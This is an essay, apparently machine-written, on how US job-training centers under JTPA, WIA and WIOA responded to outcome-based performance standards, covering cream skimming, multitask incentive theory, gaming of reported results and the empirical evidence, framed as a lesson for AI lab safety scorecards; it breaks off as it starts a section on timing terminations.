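# What job-training performance standards teach about gaming of AI lab safety scorecards

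## How were US job-training programs judged by their results?

In July 2026, a panel of seven experts graded nine AI companies on safety for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and three companies failed. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the grades to put reputational pressure on the companies. Economists have studied at length how organizations respond to published scores of their work in US job training. The federal government has scored local training programs since the 1980s and based part of their pay on the scores.

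Three laws have governed these programs in turn. The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), passed in 1982, introduced results-based scoring to public job training. The Workforce Investment Act (WIA), passed in 1998, replaced it in July 2000, keeping the basic design but changing the measures and how officials set targets. The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) followed in 2014, and its rules were still in force in mid-2026. That April, a House committee approved, on a party-line vote, a bill to renew it, as Maurer (2026) reported in *Bill Seeks to Align Workforce Development with Employer Needs*. Most of the research concerns JTPA, which ran for nearly two decades. In the late 1980s, the US Department of Labor commissioned a large experiment on it, the National JTPA Study, which covered about 20,000 people at 16 sites.

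### Who ran the programs, and whom they served

Money and instructions passed through three levels of government. The Department of Labor defined the measures and wrote the national rules. States received federal funds under a formula based on unemployment and poverty, and passed most of the money on to local areas. Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, count about 620 of these areas under JTPA, each run by a single agency, here called a training center. Each center answered to a board of local business people, elected officials, and labor and community representatives. The board decided whom to serve, what to offer and who would deliver it. Some centers trained clients themselves, but most hired outside organizations to do it.

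Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) to do a job, but the agent has aims of its own. A local government might give each person less training so that more voters get some. A nonprofit contractor might favor one ethnic or religious group, while a for-profit contractor wants profit. Congress could have tried to control these choices through regulation, but matching very different people to very different services takes local knowledge. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) argues that rules detailed enough to replace that knowledge would have been tedious to write and would probably have made the matches worse. The alternative was to score results, so that the federal government would set the goals and let the centers work out how to reach them.

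That left the centers much freedom, especially in choosing clients. To qualify for JTPA's main program, a person generally had to be poor, for example by receiving food stamps or cash assistance or by having a family income below the poverty line. At least 90 percent of enrollees had to meet a test of this kind, and the rest could have some other hardship, such as limited English. Heckman and colleagues report that annual funding covered less than 3 percent of those eligible, while Barnow and Smith put participation at less than 5 percent. Many eligible people never applied, but eligibility didn't guarantee a place, and staff had to choose among those who did apply. Congress had told them to serve those who "can benefit from, and are most in need of" training, two criteria that might favor different people.

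### One client, from application to score

A thirty-year-old woman on welfare might have applied to a training center in the autumn of 1988. The staff would have checked that she was eligible, talked to her about her schooling and work history, and decided whether to take her. If they took her, they would have formally enrolled her, and only enrolled clients counted in the center's results.

Next she gets a service, which might be a classroom course in an occupation, subsidized on-the-job training with a private employer, remedial education, or help looking for work. Training under JTPA lasted about five months on average. In the spring of 1989 the center records her termination, JTPA's word for the date a client officially leaves the program (later laws call it exit). Her outcomes count toward the center's score only from this date. If she has a job that day, she counts as employed at termination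 and her wage enters the center's average wage. Thirteen weeks later someone calls to ask whether she is working and what she earns.

After the program year ends on June 30, the center averages her results on each measure with those of everyone else who left during the year. The state compares each average with a performance standard, the level the center must reach on that measure to earn a reward or avoid a penalty.

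Some of the rules behind these averages were crude. *The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011) notes that a client who arrived with a job and left with the same job counted as employed at termination. Because the measures were averages instead of totals, a center that placed nine of its ten enrollees in jobs scored better than one that placed eighty of a hundred.

### What the government counted

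JTPA began with four measures for adults: the share of clients who had a job when they left the program, the same share among welfare recipients, the average wage, and the cost per job. In 1988 the Department of Labor added four more, measured thirteen weeks after clients left, and it later dropped the cost measure and those taken when clients left. WIA had 17 measures: four for adults, eleven for laid-off ("dislocated") workers and two age groups of young people together, and two from satisfaction surveys of clients and employers. *Performance Accountability Under Title I of the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act* (2016), in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists the six current measures for adults. The table compares the adult measures under the three laws.

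| What was measured | JTPA, 1988–89 | WIA, from 2000 | WIOA, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a job | Share employed at termination | Share employed by the end of the first quarter after exit, leaving out those who had a job at registration | Share employed in the second quarter after exit |
| Staying in work | Share employed 13 weeks after termination; average weeks worked in those 13 weeks | Of those employed in the first quarter after exit, share employed in the third | Share employed in the fourth quarter after exit; share with the same employer in the second and fourth quarters |
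| Pay, among those with jobs | Average wage at termination; average weekly earnings 13 weeks later | Change in earnings from before the program to after it | Median earnings in the second quarter after exit |
| Welfare recipients | Separate employment rates at termination and 13 weeks later | None | None |
| Cost | Spending on adults per adult employed at termination | None | None |
| Skills | None | Of those who received training, share with both a job and a credential | Share who gained a credential; share making measurable progress toward one or toward a job |

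Over the three laws, the date of measurement moves from the day a client leaves the program to as much as a year later. Most of the adult measures still describe how clients were doing after the program, without estimating how they would have done if they hadn't taken part.

### Outcome and impact

An outcome is what happened to a client after the program, whatever the cause. The impact is the difference the program made: the client's outcome with the program, minus the outcome the same client would have had without it. Barnow and Smith write this as

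Δ = Y₁ − Y₀

where Y₁ is, say, a client's earnings after taking part, Y₀ is what that client would have earned otherwise, and Δ is the impact.

In an invented example, one client leaves the program earning $400 a week and would have earned $380 without it. Another leaves earning $250 and would have earned $100 without it. The first client is the better result for the center by outcome, but the program had a larger impact on the second, whose earnings it raised by $150 a week, compared with $20 for the first.

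In the 1982 act, Congress defined the basic measures of performance as the gains in employment and earnings, and the reductions in welfare dependency, that result from taking part. The Department of Labor collected Y₁ instead.

Officials had practical reasons for counting jobs instead of measuring the training's effect. Nobody can observe Y₀, the outcome without training, for a person who was trained. The most trusted way to estimate it is a social experiment, in which researchers admit some applicants by lottery, turn others away, and compare the two groups. These experiments take years and are expensive, and random assignment is politically touchy. Researchers can also compare clients with similar people who did not take part, but then experts argue about the statistical method, and researchers still have to gather data on the comparison group. Heckman and colleagues add that feedback arriving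 years after a decision does little to motivate or inform the people who made it. Counting who has a job is quick and cheap once the routine is in place, and hardly anyone disputes the result.

Comparing clients' earnings before and after a training program tends to overstate its effect. People often enter training after their earnings have fallen, perhaps because they have just lost a job, and some would have recovered without help. Labor economists call this fall Ashenfelter's dip, after the economist who described it in 1978. In a before-and-after comparison, the whole recovery counts as an effect of the program. In JTPA's early years, the Department of Labor believed that virtually all participants were out of work when they entered, so any job afterwards could be counted as a gain. Barnow and Smith say this belief was incorrect. Even if it had been true, some participants would have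 found jobs without the program. WIA nevertheless included a before-and-after measure for years, and Heckman and colleagues call the large impacts it seemed to show highly misleading. The department eventually went back to plain earnings levels.

### Rewards and penalties

Under JTPA, 6 percent of the federal appropriation to the states was set aside for performance awards, as well as technical assistance for centers that missed their standards. For most measures, the Department of Labor based the standard on a level that about three-quarters of centers had beaten in the previous two years. Most states then used the department's formula to adjust that level for local conditions.

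States designed the awards themselves, and no two of the 16 states that Courty and Marschke examined used the same design. Indiana paid a center only if it met every standard, while Iowa paid for each standard separately. Georgia gave the full award to centers that just met their standards and paid nothing extra for exceeding them. In 1987, Illinois kept increasing the award until results were 40 percent above the standard. New Jersey paid centers according to how they ranked against one another.

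In data from the mid-1980s, the average award was about $120,000, or 7 percent of a center's budget, and the largest share any center received was 57 percent. Centers had to spend at least 70 percent of an award on training. Courty and Marschke calculate that the rest could have raised staff pay by as much as 15 percent, but it seldom did. In one survey they cite, three of 30 administrators reported paying bonuses from awards. In another, from 1994, the administrators reached at 11 centers all said they had never done so.

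WIA gave federal awards to states instead of centers. To qualify, a state had to reach at least 80 percent of its target on every measure and average 100 percent within each program area, so a strong result on one measure could make up for a weak one on another. For example, if 75 percent of clients found work against a target of 70 percent, the state scored 107 on that measure, which more than offset a score of 97 for keeping 60 percent of clients in work against a target of 62. Winning states received between $750,000 and $3 million, while a state that missed its goals two years running could lose 5 percent of its WIA grant. These sums were small compared with the $4.4 billion Congress appropriated for WIA in fiscal year 2007. If all fifty states had won the maximum, the awards would have come to about 3 percent of that amount.

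Under WIOA, money matters even less for a local center. Governors may pay local incentive grants but don't have to. A state that fails for two consecutive years loses 5 percent of the reserve its governor controls. A local area that misses the same target for three years faces reorganization, which can mean a new board. Every state must also publish each local area's results annually, whether or not the governor pays grants.

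### Why small awards could matter

Courty and Marschke offer several reasons why staff would care about the score even though they rarely saw the money. Managers of public agencies want larger budgets, either for the standing a budget brings or, if they see themselves as advocates for the poor, for what it buys their clients. Local elected officials, often mayors, had authority over many centers and liked to present awards as proof that they were winning the fight against poverty. A good score could also help a manager's career. It was more precisely defined and easier to look up than anything else about a center's work, so superiors and the public had little else to judge by, and a center that beat its standards could cite its score in response to critics.

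Heckman and colleagues similarly think WIA's state bonuses probably mattered more for the recognition than for the money. They note that praise and recognition are the only reward in most job-training systems around the world. Federal auditors found in 2002, when these bonuses were modest, that the need to meet targets might be the main factor in who got services locally. The Future of Life Institute is also counting on the desire for recognition when it grades AI companies.

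The claim that reputation motivated JTPA centers still rests mostly on reasoning about how public agencies work. The centers received money and recognition together, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects. The awards also went to the center as a whole, so a caseworker who turned away a doubtful applicant for the sake of the score shared the credit with the rest of the staff. Courty and Marschke suspect that this weakened the incentive for the staff who chose clients.

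## Why does an outcome target tempt a center to choose easy clients?

A center could meet most of its standards by enrolling people who were likely to find work anyway. This does not necessarily waste public money, and Heckman and colleagues built a model of a training center to work out when it does.

### A center with a budget and a target

In the model, each applicant would have outcome Y₀ without the program and Y₁ with it. The center has a fixed budget. It pays a set amount to enroll each client, plus whatever it spends on her training, so it has to decide how many people to serve, which ones, and how much to spend on each.

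Take first a center that only wants to do as much good as it can. It would value each applicant at

PV = Σ Δₐ / (1 + r)ᵃ − c

where Δₐ is the program's impact on her earnings a years after she enters, r is an interest rate that makes later gains count for less, and c is what she costs to serve. The center would then choose the affordable group with the largest total. How well an applicant would do on her own doesn't matter in this calculation, except where it affects how much the program can add.

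Now add a performance standard. Let M be the average outcome of the center's clients soon after they leave, and τ the standard, say 60 percent employed. The center's reward is

R if M ≥ τ, and 0 if M < τ

Because M is an average of Y₁, the center now considers both how much the program will benefit an applicant over the years and what her Y₁ will be on the day it is measured. This makes the center less inclined to enroll someone who hopes to earn a high-school equivalency certificate and then take a two-year vocational course, since she will still be studying when the center reports her result. An applicant becomes more attractive if she would find a well-paid job a week or two sooner with the center's help, even if she would gain nothing else.

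### Six applicants for three places

Suppose six people apply to a center that can serve three. The figures are invented.

| Applicant | Chance of a job without help (Y₀) | Chance of a job with help (Y₁) | Impact, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 82% | 2 |
| B | 75% | 80% | 5 |
| C | 60% | 75% | 15 |
| D | 50% | 70% | 20 |
| E | 30% | 55% | 25 |
| F | 20% | 45% | 25 |

If the center serves A, B and C, it can expect 79 percent of its clients to have jobs, far above a standard of 60 percent, but the program's average impact is 7.3 points. If it serves D, E and F, the average impact is 23.3 points, more than three times as large, but only 56.7 percent have jobs and the center misses the standard. The first group looks better because 71.7 percent of its clients would have had jobs without the program.

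The center can meet a single threshold without going as far as choosing A, B and C. If it chose C, D and E, it would expect 66.7 percent employed and an average impact of 20 points. A scheme like that of Illinois, which kept raising the award for results well above the standard, leaves less room for such a compromise.

Even a center that cares only about impact may have reason to skim, because in the model the award goes into the next year's budget. Under JTPA, clients served with award money also didn't count toward the next year's score, so a center could spend the award on people like F.

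Suppose a center has 300 places and 100 applicants of each type, and every client costs the same to serve. Serving all the Ds, Es and Fs would create 70 jobs that would not otherwise exist, but these clients' employment rate is low, so the center would have only about a 13 percent chance of reaching its standard. Replacing 60 of the Fs with Cs would create six fewer jobs but raise that chance to about 85 percent. If the award for reaching the standard were 20 percent of the budget, it would pay for 60 more clients like F and so create 15 jobs the following year. Because the swap makes the award more likely, it would gain about eleven jobs next year, on average, for the six lost now. With an award of 7 percent, the JTPA average, the swap would lose more jobs than it gained, and the center would need some other motive to make it, such as recognition.

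Some centers will choose clients to meet the target and still miss it, so they give up impact and win no award. Heckman and colleagues show that if winning is unlikely enough and the award is large enough, these losses can exceed, across the whole system, the extra good that winners do with their awards.

### If everyone gains the same

If help instead adds 10 points to every applicant's chance of a job, the center's employment rate is 81.7 percent when it serves A, B and C and 43.3 percent when it serves D, E and F. The impact is 10 points per client in both cases. Choosing the easy clients no longer reduces total impact, but it leaves out the three people least likely to find work on their own.

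Evaluations of training programs have often assumed that all trainees gain equally, which economists call the common effect model. Heckman and colleagues called cream skimming innocuous under this assumption in the 2002 version of their model. By 2011 they were more careful, writing that it does not harm efficiency but has "very unattractive equity effects". The later wording better fits Congress's instruction to consider need as well as benefit. If everyone benefits equally, need is the only basis left for choosing between applicants, but the standard pushes centers away from the neediest.

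### What counts as cream skimming

Cream skimming means choosing clients because they will raise the measured result, not because they will gain the most. Writers on training policy have often used the term more loosely, to mean avoiding people who are "hard to serve" or enrolling people who would have done well without the program. The second usage defines cream skimming by Y₀, a person's outcome without the program. Heckman and colleagues define it by Y₁, the outcome with the program, because the center's reward depends on Y₁.

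The two definitions can apply to different people. Imagine a seventh applicant whose chance of a job would rise from 30 percent to 82 percent with training. She is a poor prospect by Y₀, but a center chasing its score would want her exactly as much as A, because it gets the same credit for both. Enrolling her would also be the best use of the place, so in her case pursuing the score happens to serve the goal.

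Such people seem to have been uncommon in JTPA. The program's effects were small compared with the differences between clients, so most of the variation in Y₁ was variation in Y₀, and the two definitions would usually have picked out the same applicants. Heckman and colleagues also cite work by Bell and Orr (2002) on a training program for welfare recipients, whose caseworkers could predict fairly well how applicants would fare but not how much the program would help them. Caseworkers can therefore do quite well on the score by instinct, even though they have little basis for choosing the people who will gain most.

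"Cream" is also a relative term. Under JTPA's eligibility rules, even the most employable clients were mostly disadvantaged, and some of the people a center turned away might have been suited to one of the dozens of other training programs. Heckman and colleagues think judging whether cream skimming is good or bad takes more thought than most writers have given it.

### When easy clients are the wrong clients

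The loss of efficiency depends on how impact varies with Y₀. A standard does the most damage in cases like the table of six applicants, where impact mostly falls as Y₀ rises and never increases. The applicants who add most to the score are therefore those the program helps least.

If the most employable applicants also gained the most from training, a center would choose the same people whether it aimed to maximize impact or its score, and the standard would not reduce impact. When the match is close but imperfect, the loss is small. If impact is unrelated to Y₀, the standard does reduce efficiency, because the center passes over some people with poor prospects who would gain a lot and accepts people with good prospects who would gain less.

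The timing of gains also matters. Suppose two applicants have the same Y₀ and would gain the same amount over their lifetimes, but one would gain right after the program and the other only two years later. If the standard measures early results, the center prefers the first, even if her lifetime gain is somewhat smaller. The standard can therefore favor quick help with finding a job over long training, even if the center never considers how employable applicants are.

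This argument assumes that a center would maximize impact if left alone, but real centers may not. Some caseworkers would rather serve the worst-off applicants regardless of how much they gain, an attitude Heckman and colleagues call a "social worker mentality". If more employable applicants gain more from the program, a standard raises efficiency by moving these caseworkers toward them, though the worst-off applicants still lose their places.

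We can't tell from the model whether an outcome target does harm. That depends on three empirical facts: how impact varies with Y₀, how well early gains predict later ones, and what centers would have done without the target.

### Rewarding one duty among several

Employers face a similar problem whenever they can measure only part of a job. Economists had long treated incentive pay as a way to get more of one kind of effort that also exposes workers to bad luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered workers with several duties. Pay that depends on one duty makes people work harder at it but give less attention to the others. Their first example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drop creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the exam, and argued that a fixed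 salary would be better.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed payment can be best, using the example of a homeowner who hires a builder. The owner can check whether the work finishes on time but can't measure the builder's care. The builder will work a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how they are split between speed and care, so on a fixed fee the builder will split them as the owner asks. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, makes an hour of speed worth more to the builder than an hour of care. The builder then spends every hour on speed, and a job done with no care is worthless, so the best contract has no bonus.

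The result is this stark because every hour spent on one duty is taken from the other. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach creative thinking, the case for rewarding test scores would be stronger.

*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) studies contracts that reward something other than what the employer wants. Such contracts generally can't produce the best possible result, even with a worker who doesn't mind risk, and how far they fall short depends on how the measure relates to the goal. JTPA's outcome awards were contracts of this kind.

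### Three ways to raise a score

In another chapter of Heckman and colleagues' book, Courty and Marschke use multitask theory to classify how training centers respond. They treat each client or activity as a task. Each unit of effort on a task adds m to the center's score and v to the real goal. Putting effort e into the task costs ½ce², where c sets how fast the cost rises.

A center that cares only about its score chooses the effort e that maximizes me − ½ce², which is e = m/c. The effort that best serves the goal is v/c, so the two differ whenever m and v differ. In the table of six applicants, enrolling A adds an 82 percent chance of a job to the center's results but only 2 points to the goal. Enrolling F adds a 45 percent chance of a job to the results and 25 points to the goal.

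Courty and Marschke distinguish three kinds of distorted response:

| Kind of response | Condition | Example in job training |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting manipulation | m > 0, v = 0, c = 0: the score rises and nothing else changes | A client finishes her course without a job, and the center delays her official termination until she finds one |
| Gaming, in the narrow sense | m > 0, v ≤ 0, c ≥ 0, with either v < 0 or c > 0: the score rises, and the action does harm or wastes resources | A center cuts training short in June to improve its results for the program year |
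| Marginal misallocation | v > 0, c > 0, m ≠ v: the action does some good, but the same effort would do more elsewhere | A center pays a client's bus fares so that she still has her job at the 13-week follow-up, with money that could have gone to training |

Courty and Marschke first use "gaming" for all unintended responses to a measure, then narrow it to those that do harm or waste resources. Here it has a wide meaning and covers any action that is taken to raise a score but does not efficiently serve the goal behind it. All three rows of the table describe gaming in this sense.

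The same action can be classified differently depending on the resources it diverts. Delaying a termination is pure accounting if it only changes a date on a form. It is also gaming in the narrow sense if caseworkers track who has found a job when they could be helping clients look for one.

The state usually doesn't know how much each center has inflated its results through accounting manipulation. If it did, it could mark the scores down and the manipulation would be harmless. Because it doesn't, it pays too much to the centers that manipulate most and learns less from every center's results. Marginal misallocation calls for a different response, such as adding measures of what the first measure missed or having someone judge the work directly.

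Cream skimming that reduces efficiency is hard to prove because the misallocation is marginal, and even A gets something out of the program. A researcher who finds that staff prefer job-ready applicants has shown only that m/c is high for those applicants. To show a loss of efficiency, the researcher must also show that v/c, the gain from the program relative to its cost, is lower for them than for the people the center turned away.

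## Did training centers choose easy clients, and what did it cost?

To show that a center skimmed, researchers need to know whom it passed over. They can't observe how those people would have done in the program, so they compare traits that predict a good result, such as schooling or work history. If a center's clients look better on these traits than the people it could have served, skimming is one possible reason. The amount of skimming researchers find depends largely on whom they count as people the center could have served.

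### Clients compared with everyone eligible

Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond (1993) compared people who enrolled in JTPA in Tennessee in 1987 with a sample of eligible people in the state, drawn from a national household survey. They used a statistical model to estimate both who would enroll and who would leave with a job. Tennessee's centers placed 70.7 percent of their clients in jobs. The model's estimate for a random draw from everyone eligible was 61.6 percent, so selection of some kind had added about nine placements per hundred clients.

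Eligible people did some of that selecting themselves, by not applying. Barnow and Smith point out that many were poor people with steady jobs and many others weren't looking for work, and neither group had much reason to apply. The nine points reflect these people's choices as well as the center's. Barnow and Smith think comparisons of this kind probably overstate how much the centers skimmed.

### People who never reached the center

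*The determinants of participation in a social program* (Heckman and Smith 2004) divides entry into JTPA into five steps: being eligible, knowing about the program, applying, being accepted and formally enrolling. Heckman and Smith (2011) reworked the results in *Do the Determinants of Program Participation Data Provide Evidence of Cream Skimming?* to look for signs of skimming. Congress wrote the eligibility rules and centers did little marketing, so caseworkers can't have caused much of any gap in participation between groups that arises at the first two steps.

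Heckman and Smith used a national survey to study eligibility. For the later steps, they used data from four centers in the National JTPA Study, in Corpus Christi, Fort Wayne, Jersey City and Providence, where interviewers had also questioned eligible people who didn't take part. Only 35 percent of the men and 42 percent of the women in this group recognized the program's local name, and only 13 percent of the men and 19 percent of the women also knew that they qualified.

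The table shows, in percentage points, how much each step raised or lowered an adult woman's chance of taking part. The overall chance was around 3 percent, so even a few tenths of a point matter. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Women compared | Eligibility | Awareness | Application and acceptance | Enrollment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women, compared with white women | +0.18 | +0.05 | −0.01 | −0.03 | +0.18 |
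| Women with under 10 years of schooling, compared with 12 years | +0.12 | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Women with family income above $15,000, compared with under $3,000 | −0.34 | +0.01 | −0.09 | +0.04 | −0.38 |

Women who had left school early were as likely to take part as high-school graduates only because more of them were eligible. Among eligible women, the early leavers took part less often, and about three-quarters of that gap came from not knowing about the program. A researcher who compared only eligible women with clients might miss this and conclude that caseworkers had avoided the early leavers.

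Lack of awareness explains less for men, accounting for only a third of the gap in acceptance between eligible men with under ten years of schooling and those with twelve. The rest arose between hearing of the program and being accepted. Heckman and Smith had no separate record of who applied, so they had to treat the person's decision to apply and the staff's decision to accept as one step. This is a serious weakness because caseworkers sometimes required extra visits to weed out people who didn't seem serious, and a person they discouraged looks the same in the data as one who lost interest.

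### People the center could turn away

Corpus Christi was the only center in the national study with reliable records on everyone who applied, and it accepted about a third of them. Heckman, Smith and Taber (1996) predicted each applicant's earnings over the next 18 months and how much the program would raise them, then compared the people who got in with those who didn't. The accepted group had clearly lower predicted earnings, which is the opposite of cream skimming. They also had somewhat larger predicted gains, though the evidence for this was weak.

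The researchers, who had dealt with the staff, attributed the pattern to the staff's strong wish to help the worst off. That may be right, but applicants could also find work while they waited and stop coming. The people who stayed would then be less employable on average, even if caseworkers had no preference.

Staff had the strongest reason to skim between acceptance and enrollment, because only enrolled clients counted toward the score. Heckman and Smith found some signs of skimming at this step. Accepted women on food stamps were about 5 percentage points less likely to enroll than similar women who weren't, and young men who had never worked were 13 points less likely to enroll than young men with jobs. Adults with family incomes above $15,000 were 10 to 14 points more likely to enroll than those with incomes under $3,000, but skimming need not explain this gap. JTPA rarely paid clients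 a stipend, so people with other money in the household could better afford to spend months in a classroom.

Heckman and Smith put most weight on differences between the centers. With on-the-job training, staff could wait to enroll a client until an employer agreed to take her. They argue that centers relying on this kind of training therefore enrolled fewer of the people they accepted. Fort Wayne fits this argument well, but Jersey City doesn't. Jersey City recommended classroom training for 46 percent of its clients, the highest share of the four centers, yet accepted adults there were 27 to 29 percentage points less likely to enroll than similar people in Corpus Christi, where staff recommended on-the-job training for about half. With only four centers, one exception weakens the argument considerably.

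Centers could also have skimmed in ways these data would miss. Every state in the national study used the Department of Labor's formula to adjust standards for the kinds of clients a center served. If the formula worked, a center gained nothing by choosing a high-school graduate over a dropout, because its standard rose to match. It could still gain by choosing the more determined of two graduates, and a researcher who knew only their schooling, age and welfare status could not detect this. Courty, Kim and Marschke found in *Curbing Creamskimming* that caseworkers did enroll more people from particular groups when the incentives for serving those groups rose.

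### Fifty places and 221 applicants

For a chapter of Heckman and colleagues' book, Carolyn Heinrich watched caseworkers choose clients to find what surveys miss. She studied an agency in the Chicago area that hired outside organizations to recruit and train its clients. One of its programs had 221 applicants and took 50. Heinrich interviewed the staff and read their case notes. She also had the program's two caseworkers choose clients again from a set of real files and told them to assume that every kind of training was available.

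The agency's contracts gave providers strong reasons to focus on their scores. Officials choosing among bids gave the most weight to the placement rate a provider promised, the cost per placement and the average wage. A provider that reached at least 90 percent of its goals for enrollment, placements and spending could earn extra points in the next round. Barnow and Smith add that the contracts often demanded better results than the agency's own standards did, in case a few providers fell short. Congress shifted attention toward longer-lasting jobs in 1988, but the agency didn't change how its contracts measured job retention until 1992, and then in fewer than a quarter of them.

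One intake worker described an applicant who had lost a skilled, well-paid job and was hoping his employer would call him back. Expecting an easy placement, the worker enrolled him and assigned him to job search. The employer called him back, and the provider got credit for the placement.

Heinrich calls this direct cream skimming. She also describes an indirect kind, in which a center turns no one away but arranges its services so that certain people don't apply or don't persist. A center can do this through its office locations, the courses it offers, and the number of appointments it requires before a decision. Applicants to this program met with staff four times on average. Someone without child care or a car might have given up after two meetings, and the records would show only that she stopped coming.

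The caseworkers did not just pick the most employable people, however. They treated weak basic skills, a thin work history and single parenthood as reasons to accept someone if they thought the program could help her overcome them. They sent people with serious medical or mental health problems elsewhere. They also looked for motivation, which might predict both a good placement and a real gain from training. Heinrich concludes that both kinds of skimming appeared to occur. Her study provides good evidence of how performance targets reach caseworkers, but that evidence comes from one agency and, for the selection exercise, from two people.

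Broader comparisons suggest that the details of a target matter. Dickinson and colleagues (1988) found that centers that paid contractors by results served more members of minority groups, and about as many welfare recipients and people with other barriers to work. The researchers had expected these centers to serve fewer disadvantaged people. However, contracts that demanded higher starting wages reduced service to welfare recipients.

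### What auditors and officials reported

In 1991, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, alleged that JTPA centers pursuing awards and recognition often steered women and members of minorities into the least productive training or denied them training. Heckman and Smith's figures partly support this claim. In three of their four age and sex groups, Black people were more likely than white people to qualify for JTPA and to know about it, but less likely to get through the acceptance and enrollment steps. Heckman and Smith say the auditors' concern "may not have been misplaced", and that staff discretion may have played a part.

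The incentive to skim grew under WIA, which replaced the adjustment formula with negotiated targets. In a 2002 report, the Department of Labor described a brief survey of states in which its Chicago office found local areas registering only half as many people as JTPA had enrolled. Start-up trouble may explain some of the drop, but the department also saw signs that areas were reluctant to register people who might hurt their results, especially on the earnings measure. Some areas were choosing people by their chance of success instead of their need for help. A GAO report from the same year also found that targets might be the main factor in who got services.

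Audits and interviews can show that staff understand an incentive and, if staff are candid, that they act on it, but not how many people lost a place or whether staff would have turned them away anyway. Both 2002 reports also date from WIA's first two years, so they can't show how centers choose clients under WIOA. In 2011 Heckman and Smith were still using JTPA records from the late 1980s, because nobody had collected similar data on WIA.

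### Did the easy clients gain less?

Skimming wastes money only if the clients that centers choose gain less from training than the ones they leave out. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, used the lottery in the National JTPA Study to test this. The lottery shows the average gain for a group but not each person's gain, so the researchers needed a way to tell whether people with good prospects gained more or less than others.

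The first method assumes that training doesn't change people's rank in earnings. The woman who would have had the median earnings with training would also have had the median without it, and the same holds at every other rank. The gain at each rank is then the difference in earnings between the trained and untrained groups at that rank.

For women, this gain was zero in the bottom fifth, who earned nothing over the next 18 months with or without the program. It was fairly steady at about $800 from there to the 90th percentile, then rose in the top tenth. On this reading, choosing a woman at the 70th percentile over one at the 40th does not reduce total earnings, while places reserved for the bottom fifth would raise no one's earnings. Men's gains were also fairly steady over the lower half, but the estimates were less precise.

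The second method makes no assumption about ranks. It compares the average gain in groups that staff could recognize at intake, such as welfare recipients. Heckman and colleagues ran 16 comparisons for each sex and found statistically significant differences in four of them for women and one for men. Two stand out, because they point in opposite directions:

| Group at intake | Estimated earnings gain | Margin of error (one standard error) |
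|---|---|---|
| Women on welfare, over 30 months | $3,624 | $1,631 |
| Women not on welfare, over 30 months | −$947 | $1,462 |
| Men with a job, over 18 months | $2,839 | $1,146 |
| Men out of the labor force, over 18 months | −$2,194 | $1,659 |

Women on welfare tended to earn less later, and a center that avoided them to protect its score would have turned away the women who gained most from training. Men with jobs tended to do well later and also gained most, so choosing them would have been efficient. Neither result is solid, because women on welfare and other women had almost the same earnings gain over the first 18 months, and the difference in gains between men with jobs and other men was no longer statistically significant at 30 months.

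Cragg (1997) compared states that rewarded results more strongly with states that rewarded them less. In a national survey of young people, past work experience strongly predicted employment after JTPA, so a center concerned with its score would look for experienced applicants. Yet the earnings of people with more experience rose less between the periods before and after the program. This suggests that skimming reduced the program's benefit, but before-and-after comparisons also count earnings recoveries that would have happened anyway.

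In their 2002 article, Heckman and colleagues said that cream skimming produced only small gains or losses in efficiency. The 2011 chapter opens by reporting little evidence of a cost and perhaps a small gain, but after the detailed results it says the data "do not make a loud statement in either direction". That last conclusion fits the estimates best. If the true difference between women on and off welfare was near the estimate of about $4,600, skimming on welfare status would have been costly, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish or rule out that cost.

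The loss may also have been modest because caseworkers were probably poor judges of who would gain most. Without a standard, they would have chosen clients on some other basis, such as need or local politics, that may have had just as little to do with gains. JTPA may have lost a lot compared with an ideal center that could predict every client's gain, but probably much less compared with what real caseworkers would have done without a standard.

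Evidence from the Netherlands fits this, although the incentives there were much stronger. Dutch authorities moved in stages from paying private job-placement firms partly by results to paying them entirely by results. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied unemployed and disabled workers assigned to these firms between 2002 and 2005. Their difference-in-differences design compared the change in results where the contract changed with the change over the same period where it did not, which removes any lasting differences between the groups and any trend they share. They found that firms did select easier clients, but this had little effect on placement rates.

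### How much did cream skimming matter?

Barnow and Smith begin their review by saying that performance systems succeeded in inducing cream skimming. Heckman and Smith play the problem down, stressing that it gets a lot of attention given how little strong evidence there is. The two positions, both of which Jeffrey Smith helped write, are closer than they sound. By the end of their review, Barnow and Smith call the evidence of skimming in JTPA modest. They add that nothing shows it would have been absent without federal standards, because local politics might have produced it too.

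Much of the remaining disagreement comes from a difference in subject. Barnow and Smith discuss how staff responded to an incentive, while Heckman and Smith mainly explain why JTPA's clients differed from the eligible population. Caseworkers in Illinois could have considered the placement rate when choosing 50 people from 221, even if most eligible people in the county had never heard of the program. If policymakers want more high-school dropouts in training, Heckman and Smith's results suggest that, for women, advertising might do more than changing the performance standard. Advertising would not help a dropout who had already applied and been turned away.

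Whatever the average effect on efficiency, an applicant who was passed over lost the training, even if the person who took her place gained just as much. A center that passed over needier applicants was also failing at part of the job Congress had given it.

It is unclear how often this happened. The Corpus Christi results suggest that one center favored the people with the worst prospects, while the enrollment figures for women on food stamps and for Black applicants suggest that other centers sometimes favored those with the best. None of the American researchers saw the same centers with and without a performance standard, so they can't say how many of the people turned away would have got in without one.

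## How did centers raise their reported results without helping clients more?

Besides choosing its clients, a center had some freedom to choose when to count them. A client's result entered the score on the day staff recorded her termination from the program, so by picking that day well they could raise the center's employment rate without finding anyone a job.

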